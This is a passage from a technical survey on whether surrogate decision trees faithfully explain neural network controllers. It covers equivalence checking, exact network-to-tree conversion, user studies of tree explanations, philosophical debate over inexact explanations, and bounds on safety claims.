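The searches described so far look for states where a policy fails, but a solver can also check directly whether two policies ever choose different actions. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) study this question for pairs of networks, such as a large network and a compressed copy, in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*. Two networks are top-1 equivalent on a set of inputs if the same output is highest in both for every input in the set. For policies that pick the action with the highest output, this means they choose the same action in every state in the set, including states that no test would reach.

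Their method sends a whole region of inputs through both networks. The networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged. The method splits the region wherever a unit switches between the two. Both networks are linear within each final piece, so a standard optimization routine can find the largest difference between them there. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. The first exact version took about 15 hours (54,390 seconds) on nine benchmark problems, and Teuber and colleagues then worked on speeding it up.

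They also consider $\varepsilon$-equivalence, which requires the output values themselves to differ by less than $\varepsilon$ for every input in the set, and so can be a much stricter condition. They prove that deciding whether it holds is coNP-complete. A disagreement is quick to check once found, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exists.

A decision tree would make half of the problem easy, because its leaves already divide the state space into boxes with one action each. For every "push left" leaf, the solver would check whether the network ever outputs "push right" inside that box. A tree with 16 leaves would need 16 such checks, each involving only one network.

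For a small tree, however, the solver will almost always find that the policies differ. The tree's staircase-shaped boundary can't match a slanted one, so the solver may return a state next to one of the steps, which is predictable without a solver. It would be more informative to restrict the search, for example to states where the pole leans more than 8 degrees or where the network strongly prefers one action. A proof that the policies never differ in such a region would be useful even if they differ elsewhere.

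$\varepsilon$-equivalence is the natural condition for continuous actions, but it applies to one decision at a time. In the earlier invented example, the chattering pendulum tree is $\varepsilon$-equivalent to its network near the vertical for any $\varepsilon$ above 0.1, yet the tree keeps the pole swinging.

### The exact probability of a disagreement

If two policies do differ somewhere, it helps to know how often. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, describe a way to calculate this without sampling. For a surrogate, a teacher and a probability density $p(s)$ over states, the agreement rate is

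$$P(\text{agree})=\int \mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(s)=\pi^*(s)]\;p(s)\,ds$$

Their method writes both policies as logical combinations of linear inequalities, divides the state space into pieces where both actions are fixed, and integrates the density over the pieces where the actions match. The two policies can be of different types, such as a network and a set of trees. For the staircase and the diagonal, with all states in the square equally likely, the calculation would give a disagreement rate of exactly 1/32. The calculation would include regions that come up once in 100,000 states, which a test set can easily miss. One can also restrict it to a region, such as the states where the pole is close to falling.

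The result is only as accurate as the density, which here describes how often a policy visits each state. There is usually no formula for this, so one would have to fit a model to rollouts, and that model may be wrong about rare states. Morettin and colleagues also focus on single decisions rather than sequences, so the method doesn't show what happens after a disagreement.

Size is a further limit, because the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of units, and a piece's volume is hard to calculate when there are many variables. Morettin and colleagues call scaling beyond very simple models an open challenge. The classifier in their worked example has three inputs and two hidden layers of eight units. If one only needs to know whether agreement exceeds a threshold, the calculation can stop once the pieces counted so far add up to more than that threshold.

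### Turning a network into a tree without error

An exact conversion would remove the disagreements. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts ReLU networks with a fixed set of actions into trees that choose the same action for every input. The trees can split on weighted sums of variables, so they can represent slanted boundaries.

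One of their examples has a single hidden unit and three actions. The unit outputs $\max(x,0)$ for an input $x$, and the scores of the three actions are 0.001, 0 and the unit's output. The conversion first splits on whether the unit is active, which happens when $x$ is above 0. If the unit is inactive, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0, so the network always picks action 1. If it is active, the third score is $x$, so the tree splits again at $x = 0.001$, with action 1 below and action 3 above. The resulting tree has three leaves.

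For larger networks, the algorithm goes through the hidden units in the same way and then compares the scores of the actions. Before each split, it checks which branches an input can reach and leaves out the rest. Without this step, a network with 16 hidden units could need $2^{16}$, or 65,536, branches for the units alone.

Chang and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of inputs, layers and actions, the size of the tree grows at most as a power of the width of the widest hidden layer. The exponent can be large because it increases with the number of inputs and layers. With two hidden layers, doubling their width multiplies the upper limit on tree size by 16 for MountainCar, which has two inputs, and by 256 for cart-pole, which has four. The limit is too large to be useful for a network that takes an image with thousands of pixels.

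Their networks were small enough to avoid this problem. The cart-pole networks in their main verification tests had one or two hidden layers of eight units, and one of the MountainCar networks had two layers of 32. The algorithm converted every network they tried in less than a minute.

The conversion was meant to speed up proofs, with the tree used for checking and the network for control. When the states the system could reach were calculated one step at a time, checking the tree was up to 21 times as fast as checking the network for MountainCar and up to twice as fast for cart-pole. Proofs that covered a whole run at once remained very slow, taking more than 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) even for the three-leaf MountainCar tree once the run was longer than 64 steps. For cart-pole, neither trees nor networks could be checked within that time for runs longer than 10 steps.

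A property proved for an exact tree also holds for its network, because the two are the same function. But the tree is no simpler than the network's behaviour, and each split may combine all the inputs, so a person would probably learn little from reading a large exact tree. It could instead be used to check a small, readable tree. Wherever a leaf of the small tree overlaps a leaf of the exact tree that has a different action, the small tree differs from the network, and a solver can describe the overlap precisely. Comparing a 16-leaf tree with a 1,000-leaf tree would take at most 16,000 simple checks.

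## Surrogates used to explain controllers to people

A solver can list the states in which a small tree differs from the network it imitates, but people usually just read the tree. They look at which variables it tests, infer what the network does, and act on that, for example by redesigning the network or deciding whether to deploy it. A few researchers have described doing this with realistic controllers, and others have run experiments with human readers.

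### What a tree suggested about a video-streaming network

Pensieve, a neural network from 2017, chooses the picture quality of internet video. The video comes in chunks of a few seconds, each available at six bitrates from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). Before each chunk, the network uses measurements such as recent download speeds and the amount of buffered video to pick a bitrate. Its score rises with picture quality and falls when the video stalls or the bitrate changes.

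Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, distilled Pensieve into a tree with 200 leaves, using the same sampling weights as VIPER. The tree's average score was within 0.6% of the network's, but it chose the same bitrate only 84.3% of the time.

The tree splits on the bitrate of the previous chunk in its first two layers, unlike existing methods for choosing bitrates. Meng and colleagues concluded that Pensieve relies heavily on this input. They connected the input directly to the network's output layer and trained the new design alongside the old one. The new design scored 5.1% higher on average in tests and reached the old design's score 23 hours sooner.

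The redesign succeeded, but that doesn't confirm that the original network relied on the previous bitrate. The score penalizes bitrate changes, so the previous bitrate is useful to any controller in this task. Making it more prominent could have helped even if the original network had largely ignored it.

The tree might also have split on the previous bitrate because this input is the network's own last decision. Suppose the network ignored it and used only the average of several recent download speeds. Speeds often change little from one chunk to the next, so the network would mostly repeat its last choice. A tree that tests one variable at a time needs many splits to reproduce an average, but a single split on the previous bitrate would predict the next choice quite well. The tree could therefore easily put the previous bitrate at the top even if the network never used it.

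A direct check would be to change only the previous bitrate in recorded states and count how often Pensieve's choice changes. Hiding the opponent's paddle in Pong was a similar check, and it gave much better evidence of what that network relied on than a split in a tree would have.

### A bad habit that the network really had

Meng and colleagues did test another observation on Pensieve itself. Both the tree and the neural network rarely chose two of the middle bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kbps. This could have been a harmless result of the network conditions in the data, so the researchers simulated connections with constant speeds from 300 to 4,500 kbps.

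On a 3,000 kbps connection, the best policy is to always choose 2,850 kbps, and three simpler methods settled on it. Pensieve chose 2,850 kbps for only 0.4% of chunks and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300 kbps, which lowered its score. The tree switched in the same way. On a 1,300 kbps connection, the tree and Pensieve also scored nearly the same (0.986 and 0.983), and one of the simpler methods beat both with 1.050.

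Here the tree accurately reflected a weakness of the network, whereas several of the surrogates discussed earlier smoothed out their teachers' erratic behaviour. But counting the network's own choices would have revealed the weakness without a tree, and other researchers had already reported it.

The tree was more useful for the repair. Meng and colleagues resampled the training data so that each neglected bitrate made up about 1% of it, then fitted a new tree. This tree scored about 1% higher than the network on average because they had deliberately made it diverge from the network.

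To find out why the network avoided these bitrates, the researchers looked at its output probabilities, which a tree with one action per leaf can't show. On the 3,000 kbps connection, the network gave the best bitrate a surprisingly low probability, but it didn't give any alternative a high one either. The researchers suggest that training may have kept reinforcing four bitrates that worked reasonably well until the network stopped choosing the other two. They also suggest that training may not have included such steady connections, and the tree is compatible with both explanations.

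Meng and colleagues also distilled AuTO, which schedules data flows in data centres, and used one of the resulting trees to replace its network rather than to explain it. The tree agreed with the network on 93.6% of decisions and made decisions about 27 times as fast.

Trees can raise similar suspicions about classifiers. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool that turns a trained model and its training data into a decision tree and a report on how far to trust the model. The paper uses Trustee on published models to identify shortcut learning, where a model relies on a clue that works only in a particular dataset, as well as spurious correlations and weakness on unfamiliar inputs. A suspected shortcut is easier to check in a classifier than in a policy, because one can change the clue in recorded examples and run the classifier again,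 and its answer to one example doesn't affect the next. Making the same change to a policy's recorded inputs tests only single decisions, and a simulator is needed to find the effect on a whole run.

A case report can show that a surrogate tree's suggestion was right, provided that someone tested it on the network. But we can't use case reports to estimate how often such suggestions are right, because engineers are unlikely to publish a paper about a tree that misled them.

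### Reading the tree correctly

Qian and colleagues tested whether people can use a decision tree. They gave 50 participants a tree for MsPacman and four game states, and asked which action the tree would choose in each state. They recorded the answers and response times. Participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

One question gives feature 2 as 6,187.522, feature 4 as 765.015 and feature 12 as 6,892.513. However, the MsPacman tree in the preprint starts with a test on feature 13, and the questions give no value for that feature. They fit a different tree, from an earlier paper by two of the same researchers. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, ran the same kind of study with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. A reader can answer the question from their tree in three steps:

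1. Feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, so go left and choose action 7.

The 50 participants therefore probably saw the earlier tree, or at least questions written for it. That tree came from an older method that fitted surrogates to a few states near the boundaries between actions (36 for MsPacman). The study probably didn't measure how well people can read the newer trees for which the preprint reports agreement and return.

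With either tree, an answer is correct if it matches the tree's output, so someone can get every question right without learning anything true about the network. Qian and Zhao report a tree for RoadRunner that scored higher than its network but agreed with it on only 54.7% of states. Someone who read this tree perfectly and used it to predict the network's actions would be wrong in 45.3% of states.

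More generally, suppose people read a tree correctly in a share $r$ of states, and the tree agrees with the network in a share $a$ of the same states. Whenever only one of these two steps goes wrong, the person's answer differs from the network's action. If both go wrong, the errors may happen to cancel out. The share of states in which people correctly predict the network is therefore between

$$r+a-1 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-|r-a|$$

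For $r = 95\%$ and $a = 54.7\%$, the range is 49.7% to 59.7%. Clearer trees and better instructions can raise $r$, but even people who read the tree perfectly can't exceed $a$.

The trust ratings have a similar problem. The four questions never show participants what the network would do, so participants can't judge how well the tree matches it. Qian and colleagues also describe a task in which people watch paired clips of the two policies and rate their trust in each. Such clips could show an obvious difference in playing style, but not which branches of the tree are unreliable.

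### Turning a branch into an explanation in words

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* asks people to predict the agent's behavior rather than the distilled tree's. For a given state, the method follows the tree from the top to a leaf, converts the tests along the way into text, and prompts a language model to explain the agent's action in ordinary words.

The main experiments use a grid world where a medic and an engineer search rooms for victims, some of them under rubble. One kind of agent clears rubble and rescues victims as soon as it finds them. Another explores all the rooms first. The agents follow hand-written rules, so the researchers know the true reason for every action and can check the explanations against it. They couldn't do this with a neural teacher, whose reasons nobody knows, but results from hand-written rules may not carry over to neural networks.

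The hardest cases are states where both kinds of agent would do the same thing, such as walking east towards an unexplored room that is also on the way to some rubble. An expert checked 20 explanations by GPT-4 for each combination of agent and method. The table shows how often the explanations correctly identified the agent's strategy and its immediate goal in these ambiguous states.

| Information about the agent's behaviour | Strategy, rescuing agent | Strategy, exploring agent | Goal, rescuing agent | Goal, exploring agent |
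|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 90% | 90% | 85% | 35% |
| Examples of states and actions | 60% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| None | 70% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 tended to describe any agent in a rescue task as trying to rescue people as quickly as possible. The tree's path corrected this because it tested only whether rooms were unexplored and included nothing about rubble. Even with the path, the explanations usually got the exploring agent's immediate goal wrong, so a reader would have learned the general plan along with some false details.

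A path also covers only the current decision. GPT-4 predicted the rescuing agent's next action from its own explanation with 80% accuracy when the agent was still on its way to a goal. Accuracy fell to 40% when the agent was about to reach its goal, lower than the 65% GPT-4 achieved without any information about the agent's behaviour. The path contained the rules for finishing the current job but often lacked the rules for choosing the next one.

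The researchers then asked 29 participants to watch an agent and predict its next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation came from the language model, using either the tree path or example states and actions, from a template that put the path into text, or from a human expert.

The odds of a correct prediction, meaning correct answers divided by wrong ones, were 4.0 times as high with the path-based explanation as with no explanation. They were 14.2 times as high as with the example-based explanation and 18.1 times as high as with the template. If people got half of the predictions right without help, and the three comparisons share this baseline, they got 80% right with the path-based explanation, 22% with the example-based one and 18% with the template. The example-based explanation and the template would then have made people's predictions considerably worse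 than no explanation did.

The template and the best explanation used the same path through the same tree, so wording alone can determine whether a surrogate helps people, even when its agreement with the agent stays the same. Participants did about as well with the path-based explanations as with the human expert's. The difference was not significant, though a study of 29 people could have missed a moderate one.

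### Explanations that people like and errors they miss

The same participants compared pairs of explanations for helpfulness. They had no significant preference between path-based and example-based explanations, although the path-based ones led to far better predictions. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an example-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy, but had rated it as equally good or better because it could have been true of some other agent. Asking people which explanation they find helpful is therefore a poor way to find out which one matches the agent.

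Participants also marked any false statements or illogical reasoning they noticed. Their marks had no significant relationship with the real errors, and the researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors. The evidence for this is limited because the estimate is imprecise. The odds of marking an explanation as faulty were an estimated 1.6 times as high if it contained an error, but the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10, so people may be anywhere from unable to spot such errors to fairly good at it.

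Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an interpretation can be wrong but expect that operators "could easily spot" the rare mistakes, since the interpretations are concise and easy to understand. They report no test of this with operators. A reader who already knows what the network does can easily check a short, clear rule, but most readers consult the tree because they don't know.

### How a plausible surrogate changed trust

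Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that an explanation that looks right can badly mislead people. They surveyed 47 law students about which facts a system should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and were most in favor of earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then designed a classifier to use race and gender and ignore the two factors the students favored most.

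They also prepared three surrogates that agreed closely with the classifier but used different facts. In the main experiment, each of 41 students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the surrogates and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Agreement with the classifier | Participants who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
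| Surrogate with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, so the percentages are uncertain, but the contrast between 10% and 88% is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The two surrogates being compared differ in agreement by less than one percentage point. In their comments, participants mostly justified their decisions by whether race and gender appeared in the rules. Most of them trusted the model when race and gender were missing, even though the researchers had told them that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

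A surrogate can leave out an input that the classifier uses, because other inputs often carry the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even when the surrogate agrees perfectly with the classifier. In their example, two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. The classifier answers "yes" if $x_2\geq 0$, and the surrogate answers "yes" if $x_1\geq 0$. Their answers match in every case that occurs, even though the classifier uses a forbidden input and the surrogate uses an approved one.

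This experiment used a classifier and surrogates designed to mislead. An ordinary distilled tree isn't designed to mislead, but its fitting algorithm may also choose any of several inputs that carry the same information, such as either of two Pensieve inputs if they nearly always rise and fall together. An operator who approves or rejects the network because of the variables in the tree is making the same kind of judgement as the law students.

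Access to more than one surrogate may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore several explanations of the same classifier, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. This is encouraging, but with six people the true rate of trust could be as high as about 64%.

### Whether readers notice where the match ends

These user studies measured whether people can read a tree, predict an agent's behavior, spot false statements or decide whether to trust a model, but not whether they can identify the states where a surrogate stops matching its network. Spotting false statements comes closest, but a language model can accurately describe a path through the tree even if the tree is wrong about what the agent does in that state.

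A person can use a surrogate to predict a network's decisions accurately without being able to tell when the two differ. Pensieve's tree agrees with the network on 84.3% of decisions, so someone who reads the tree correctly and always trusts it would predict 84.3% of the network's decisions and get the rest wrong.

A better test would use equal numbers of states where the tree matches the network and states where it doesn't. Readers would see the tree and a state, and say whether they would rely on the tree there. With 50 states of each kind, a reader who doubts the tree in 40 of the mismatched states and 10 of the matched ones has a useful sense of where it fails. A reader who doubts it in 25 of each does no better than guessing. It would also help to record which mismatches readers miss, since missing one in a critical state could matter far more than missing ten in harmless ones.

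The trees that Qian and colleagues print may help readers judge where a tree is likely to diverge from the network. Each leaf shows the share of its training states in which the network took the leaf's action. In one MsPacman leaf, the network chose action 7 in 75,899 of 76,141 states, or 99.7%. Agreement may be much lower in other leaves, and a careful reader could trust those less.

However, a language model's explanation in the preprint incorrectly describes the 99.7% as a sign that the agent is highly certain of its choice. The figure means that the network nearly always made the same choice in these states. If the network always takes its most probable action, the leaf would look the same even if the network had given action 7 a probability of only 51% each time. The figure also covers only states that the network visited, so readers would need a separate warning when a state is unusual.

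## Which claims about the network a surrogate can support

A surrogate that is known to differ from its network in some ways can be good evidence for some claims about the network and useless for others. Researchers disagree about whether such a surrogate explains anything. Most of that debate concerns classifiers, such as systems that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but the arguments apply to policies with a few changes.

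### Rudin's case against inexact explanations

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of a black box, a model too complicated for people to follow, "must be wrong" somewhere. If a readable model matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box. If it matches on 90% of inputs, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and people can't tell whether the one they received is correct. Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

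A surrogate that matches a model's outputs almost perfectly can still mislead about which inputs the model uses. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same dependence. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS seems to be non-linear. The formula may have used race to compensate for non-linear relationships it couldn't represent, while COMPAS itself may not use race at all. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

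Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Anyone who keeps the black box and adds an explanation has two models to debug.

The claim that a perfect copy would make the black box unnecessary is weak because it assumes that the copy is readable. The exact trees of Chang and colleagues match their networks in every state but are very hard to read. How well Rudin's advice works also depends on the task. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, points out that many developers see a large accuracy advantage for neural networks in areas such as translation and image recognition. In control, the advice works for cart-pole, where small trees trained directly on reward reached the maximum score. On some simulated robots, even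 large distilled trees fell far short of their teachers.

Rudin's worry about not knowing which tenth of cases a surrogate gets wrong is less serious for a distilled policy, because the network is usually available and anyone can check its action in the current state. But a surrogate can pass this check and still be right for the wrong reason, as ProPublica's formula may have been.

### Explanations as idealizations

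The philosopher Fleisher calls this kind of criticism the rationalization objection. As he states it, a surrogate computes a different function from the black box and doesn't match it perfectly, and a model with both faults probably gives little understanding. He accepts that surrogates have both but denies that these faults prevent understanding, because many good scientific models have them too.

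Philosophers call useful distortions in a model idealizations. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and didn't attract one another. No gas is like that, yet the law predicts pressure and volume well under many conditions. Biologists also use idealizations to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with blood from their own hunt. In their model, pairs of bats play a repeated game, the population is infinite and reproduction is asexual. These assumptions are plainly false, but they remove complications that would obscure the long-term benefit of sharing.

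According to Fleisher, a distortion is more likely to be an idealization than a mistake if it makes the model simpler, indicates which factors make no difference, or focuses attention on one causal pattern. These signs count only if the model also predicts well. His main example is LIME, a method that fits a linear formula to a classifier's behaviour around a single decision.

A small tree is simpler than the network it imitates, but a variable's absence from the tree isn't evidence that the network ignores it. CART may leave out a variable because the tree's size is limited or because another variable carries the same information. The Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues leaves out the opponent's paddle because the researchers didn't include it among the inputs. By contrast, a physicist who sets the attraction between molecules to zero has evidence that it hardly matters at low pressure.

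Fleisher claims only that nothing rules out surrogate explanations in principle. He concedes that different methods often disagree about which inputs mattered for the same decision, that adversaries can fool some methods, and that successful uses may currently be rare.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone isn't the problem but argues that each distortion has to pass a test. To save computation, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while deposits from farms travelled much further. This assumption placed too much blame on farms and was later dropped. The ideal gas law does pass, because adding terms for the interactions between molecules barely changes its predictions under the right conditions.

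Sullivan considers several tests for an explanation model $e$ of a black box $b$. The "map" rule requires

$$b(x)=e(x)\quad\text{for every input }x$$

and an agreement rate measures how close a surrogate comes to this on a set of test states. The "elimination" rule takes the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant and requires that the black box's decision stays the same without them. A surrogate can pass the map rule while using entirely different inputs from the network. Elimination would catch this, but only one decision at a time. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests elimination and suggests that an explanation may need to satisfy both rules.

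### Stating where the approximation holds

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, also compare surrogates to scientific models, but they argue that an approximate model can reliably explain a black box only if someone has documented the model's limits and its users understand them. Engineers can rely on Newtonian physics for much everyday work because they know where it breaks down, as in satellite navigation, which needs corrections from general relativity. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers mostly avoid the work of documenting and explaining such limits for surrogates.

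The philosopher Mary Hesse divided a model's properties into those known to match the real system, those known not to match, and those not yet known to do either. One could divide a surrogate's state space the same way. Cart-pole states with the pole near upright might be a tested match, states close to a staircase-shaped boundary a known mismatch, and states with the pole beyond 8 degrees untested. An agreement rate of 97% combines the first two regions and leaves out the third.

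Readers may have difficulty understanding the limits. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, a general warning didn't stop most readers of the misleading rules from trusting the classifier. A specific warning, such as "untested beyond 8 degrees", might work better, but their experiment doesn't show whether it would.

For distilled policies, this is the most useful of the three positions, because researchers can measure where a tree matches the network, even though it is hard to settle whether the tree counts as an "explanation".

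### Mechanisms missing from the copy

A related problem arises in research on the internal workings of neural networks, where researchers often fit a simpler model, a proxy, to a network's internal activations and study the proxy instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms. A proxy may therefore lack some of the original's mechanisms and contain others that the original doesn't have. If researchers find no mechanism of deception in a language model's proxy, they can't conclude that the language model has none.

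A distilled tree is a weaker basis for such conclusions because it is fitted only to the network's actions, not its activations. Suppose a cart-pole network pushes the wrong way whenever the cart is between 2.30 and 2.31 units from the centre, and no recorded rollout goes that far. A tree fitted to the rollouts could match every recorded action without containing this rule.

Barez and colleagues suggest interchange interventions to test whether a proxy's mechanism exists in the original. Suppose a tree first tests whether the pole leans left, and researchers think a group of units in the network represents the answer. They would run the network on one state where the pole leans left and one where it leans right, copy the group's activations from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the network uses those units as the tree uses its first test, it should now choose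 the action the tree would choose if the answer to that test were reversed. If this fails for many pairs of states, the tree's first test doesn't describe what those units do, however well the tree predicts the network's actions.

### Single actions and usual rules

The easiest claim to check is about one decision, such as "in this state, the network pushes left". Anyone with access to the network can enter the state and read off the action, so the surrogate is useful only if the network is unavailable, for example because its owner has released only logs and a tree. The agreement rate then estimates how likely the tree's action is to match the network's, provided that the state comes from the same source as the test states.

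The claim that the network pushed left because the pole was turning left is much stronger than the claim that it pushed left. The reason comes from the path through the surrogate tree, and querying the network for its action doesn't test that reason.

A surrogate is more helpful for finding rules that the network usually follows in ordinary operation. One path through a cart-pole tree might suggest that the network pushes left when the pole leans left and is turning left. A researcher can check this by rolling out the network again and counting how often it pushes left in the states that meet the condition. If the condition holds in 4,000 of 10,000 states and the network pushes left in 3,880 of those, it follows the rule 97% of the time.

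If the network also pushes left in 97% of the other 6,000 states, the condition makes no difference to its choice, but if it pushes left in only 20% of them, the rule describes something real about its behaviour. The 120 exceptions may be scattered along a boundary that the tree draws slightly wrong, or they may all come from two rollouts in which the cart was close to the edge of the track. In the second case, the network seems to follow a different rule near the edge.

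These counts use only the network's own actions, so they would be valid even if the rule had come from a guess. The tree suggests which rules to count. A VIPER tree may suggest poor rules for low-stakes states because of its value weighting. Otherwise, distilled trees are well suited to this kind of claim, which is roughly what Rudin means by a summary of predictions.

### Behaviour in unfamiliar states

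A claim about unfamiliar states, such as "with the pole at 10 degrees, the network pushes towards the lean", requires querying the network in those states, even if the surrogate agrees closely with it elsewhere. The racing programs completed laps on new tracks where their networks crashed, and the simplified transformers of Friedman and colleagues sometimes did worse than the originals on unfamiliar text and sometimes better. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the gaps may be larger when a task requires using one feature precisely than when several nearby clues all help. If the same is true of policies, a surrogate might be least reliable where the right action depends on an exact threshold, such as the last moment a car can brake.

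A state can be unfamiliar even when each of its variables is within the recorded range. Suppose the recorded angles go up to 10 degrees in both directions and the recorded velocities also vary widely, but the pole never leans far and moves fast at the same time. A state with a large angle and a high velocity is within both ranges, yet the data contain nothing like it. The number of training states in a leaf doesn't reliably identify such states, because a leaf can cover a huge region with all its data in one corner. The distance to the nearest recorded state is a better warning sign, although it depends on the units of each variable.

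Querying the network is enough to support a claim about which action it takes in a given state. A claim that it will recover from a 10-degree tilt requires running it from that tilt, because the pole may still fall after a correct first push.

### Two sensors that always agree

Claims about which inputs a network relies on are harder to support, because a surrogate can match the network's every action while using entirely different inputs. Suppose a cart-pole system has two sensors, A and B, that both measure the pole's angle, with positive numbers for a lean to the right, and that give equal readings in every state either policy visits. The network uses only sensor B, and pushes right if B is above zero and left otherwise. A surrogate that applies the same rule to sensor A would agree with the network in all of those states, but a reader who inferred the network's inputs from the surrogate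 would wrongly conclude that the network relies on A.

CART now fits a tree to the network's actions. Splitting on A or on B sorts the data equally well, so the choice may depend on the order of the columns or on a random number. The tree splits on A and pushes right if A is above zero. It agrees with the network on every state, including the held-out ones, and both policies behave the same way and earn the same return. An engineer reads the tree, concludes that the network relies on sensor A, and installs a backup for it.

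The explanation fails as soon as the sensors give different readings, such as when the pole leans 3 degrees to the left and one sensor is stuck at 2.

| Readings | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| A = −3, B = −3 (both sensors work) | left | left |
| A = 2, B = −3 (A is stuck) | left | right |
| A = −3, B = 2 (B is stuck) | right | left |

The network copes perfectly well when A fails. When B fails, it pushes the wrong way, and the engineer has no backup for B.

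An experiment on the network would have revealed this before any sensor broke:

1. Record states from the network's rollouts.
2. In each state, replace the reading of A with one from another randomly chosen state, and leave everything else alone.
3. Enter the altered states into the network and count how often its action changes.
4. Do the same for B.

If the pole leans left in half of the states and right in the other half, replacing A never changes the network's action, and replacing B changes it about half the time. For the tree, replacing A changes the action about half the time, and replacing B never does. This test is also a practical version of Sullivan's elimination rule. B is irrelevant to the tree's action, but the network's decisions change when B loses its connection to the pole.

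A real network would probably use both sensors. When two inputs are always equal, ordinary gradient training changes their first-layer weights by the same amount at every step, so any difference between the weights comes from their random starting values. The network might end up acting on 0.3A + 0.7B. Changing one input at a time can then underestimate how much the network depends on the angle, because the other input still carries the original angle. It helps to also replace both readings together.

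### Observing an input and changing it

Researchers who study classifiers have a similar debate about Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a model with two correlated inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model outputs $x_1$, so its average output is 0.5. Suppose the inputs are equal 90% of the time. The average output is then 0.9 in cases where $x_2$ is 1, so observing $x_2$ helps to predict the output. But setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves the average at 0.5.

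A model with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ never uses $x_2$, and its output is 0.5 above average when both inputs are 1. Shapley values based on observation credit $x_1$ with 0.3 of this and $x_2$ with 0.2, while values based on intervention give all the credit to $x_1$. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), the choice between them depends on whether one wants to be true to the model or to the data. A tree fitted to recorded actions is true to the data, but a claim about what the network relies on has to be true to the model, so it requires an intervention.

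A common objection is that interventions create unrealistic inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives an example with two correlated inputs, in which many of the altered points fall where there is little or no training data, so the model's output may be arbitrary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) mentions the compromise of intervening only with realistic combinations of inputs. This wouldn't work for the two sensors, because their readings never differ in the data, so every informative combination would count as unrealistic.

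Unrealistic combinations matter only if they could occur. A broken sensor would produce exactly the combinations in the experiment, so the network's response to them is important even if training didn't prepare it for them. But if A and B were the same sensor's reading in degrees and in radians, calculated by software that never fails, they could never disagree, and it would make no practical difference which one the tree used.

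### Safety properties

The most demanding claims concern every run, for example that the network never lets the pole lean more than 12 degrees from any start in a certain region. A proof about the tree doesn't establish this, but it may provide a useful starting point. Suppose the proof relies on an invariant $I$, the safe region that the system never leaves under the tree's control. Let $f(s,a)$ be the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The network is also safe if

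$$f(s,\pi^*(s))\in I\quad\text{for every } s\in I$$

because it starts inside the region and each of its actions leads to another state inside it. The network doesn't have to agree with the tree. It may push left where the tree pushes right, provided that both actions keep the system in $I$. A solver might be able to check this condition for a small network. A high agreement rate isn't enough, because one bad state in the region would break the proof. The shield of Zhu and colleagues applies the same check while the system is running, one state at a time.

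If this check is too difficult, one can sometimes bound the risk instead. Two deterministic policies that start together and face the same random events can differ in safety only if they disagree at some point, so

$$P(\text{network unsafe})\le P(\text{surrogate unsafe})+P(\text{at least one disagreement})$$

where each probability refers to a whole rollout. If the surrogate has an accident in 0.3% of rollouts and the policies disagree at some point in 2% of them, the network has an accident in at most 2.3%. Few surrogates match this closely. Even at 99% agreement per step, most 200-step rollouts may contain a disagreement, which makes the bound nearly useless.

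The bound doesn't help much with very rare accidents either. It can fall below one in a million only if the policies disagree in fewer than one in a million rollouts. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million simulated rollouts with no disagreements. Simulating the network that many times would provide equally good direct evidence of its safety.

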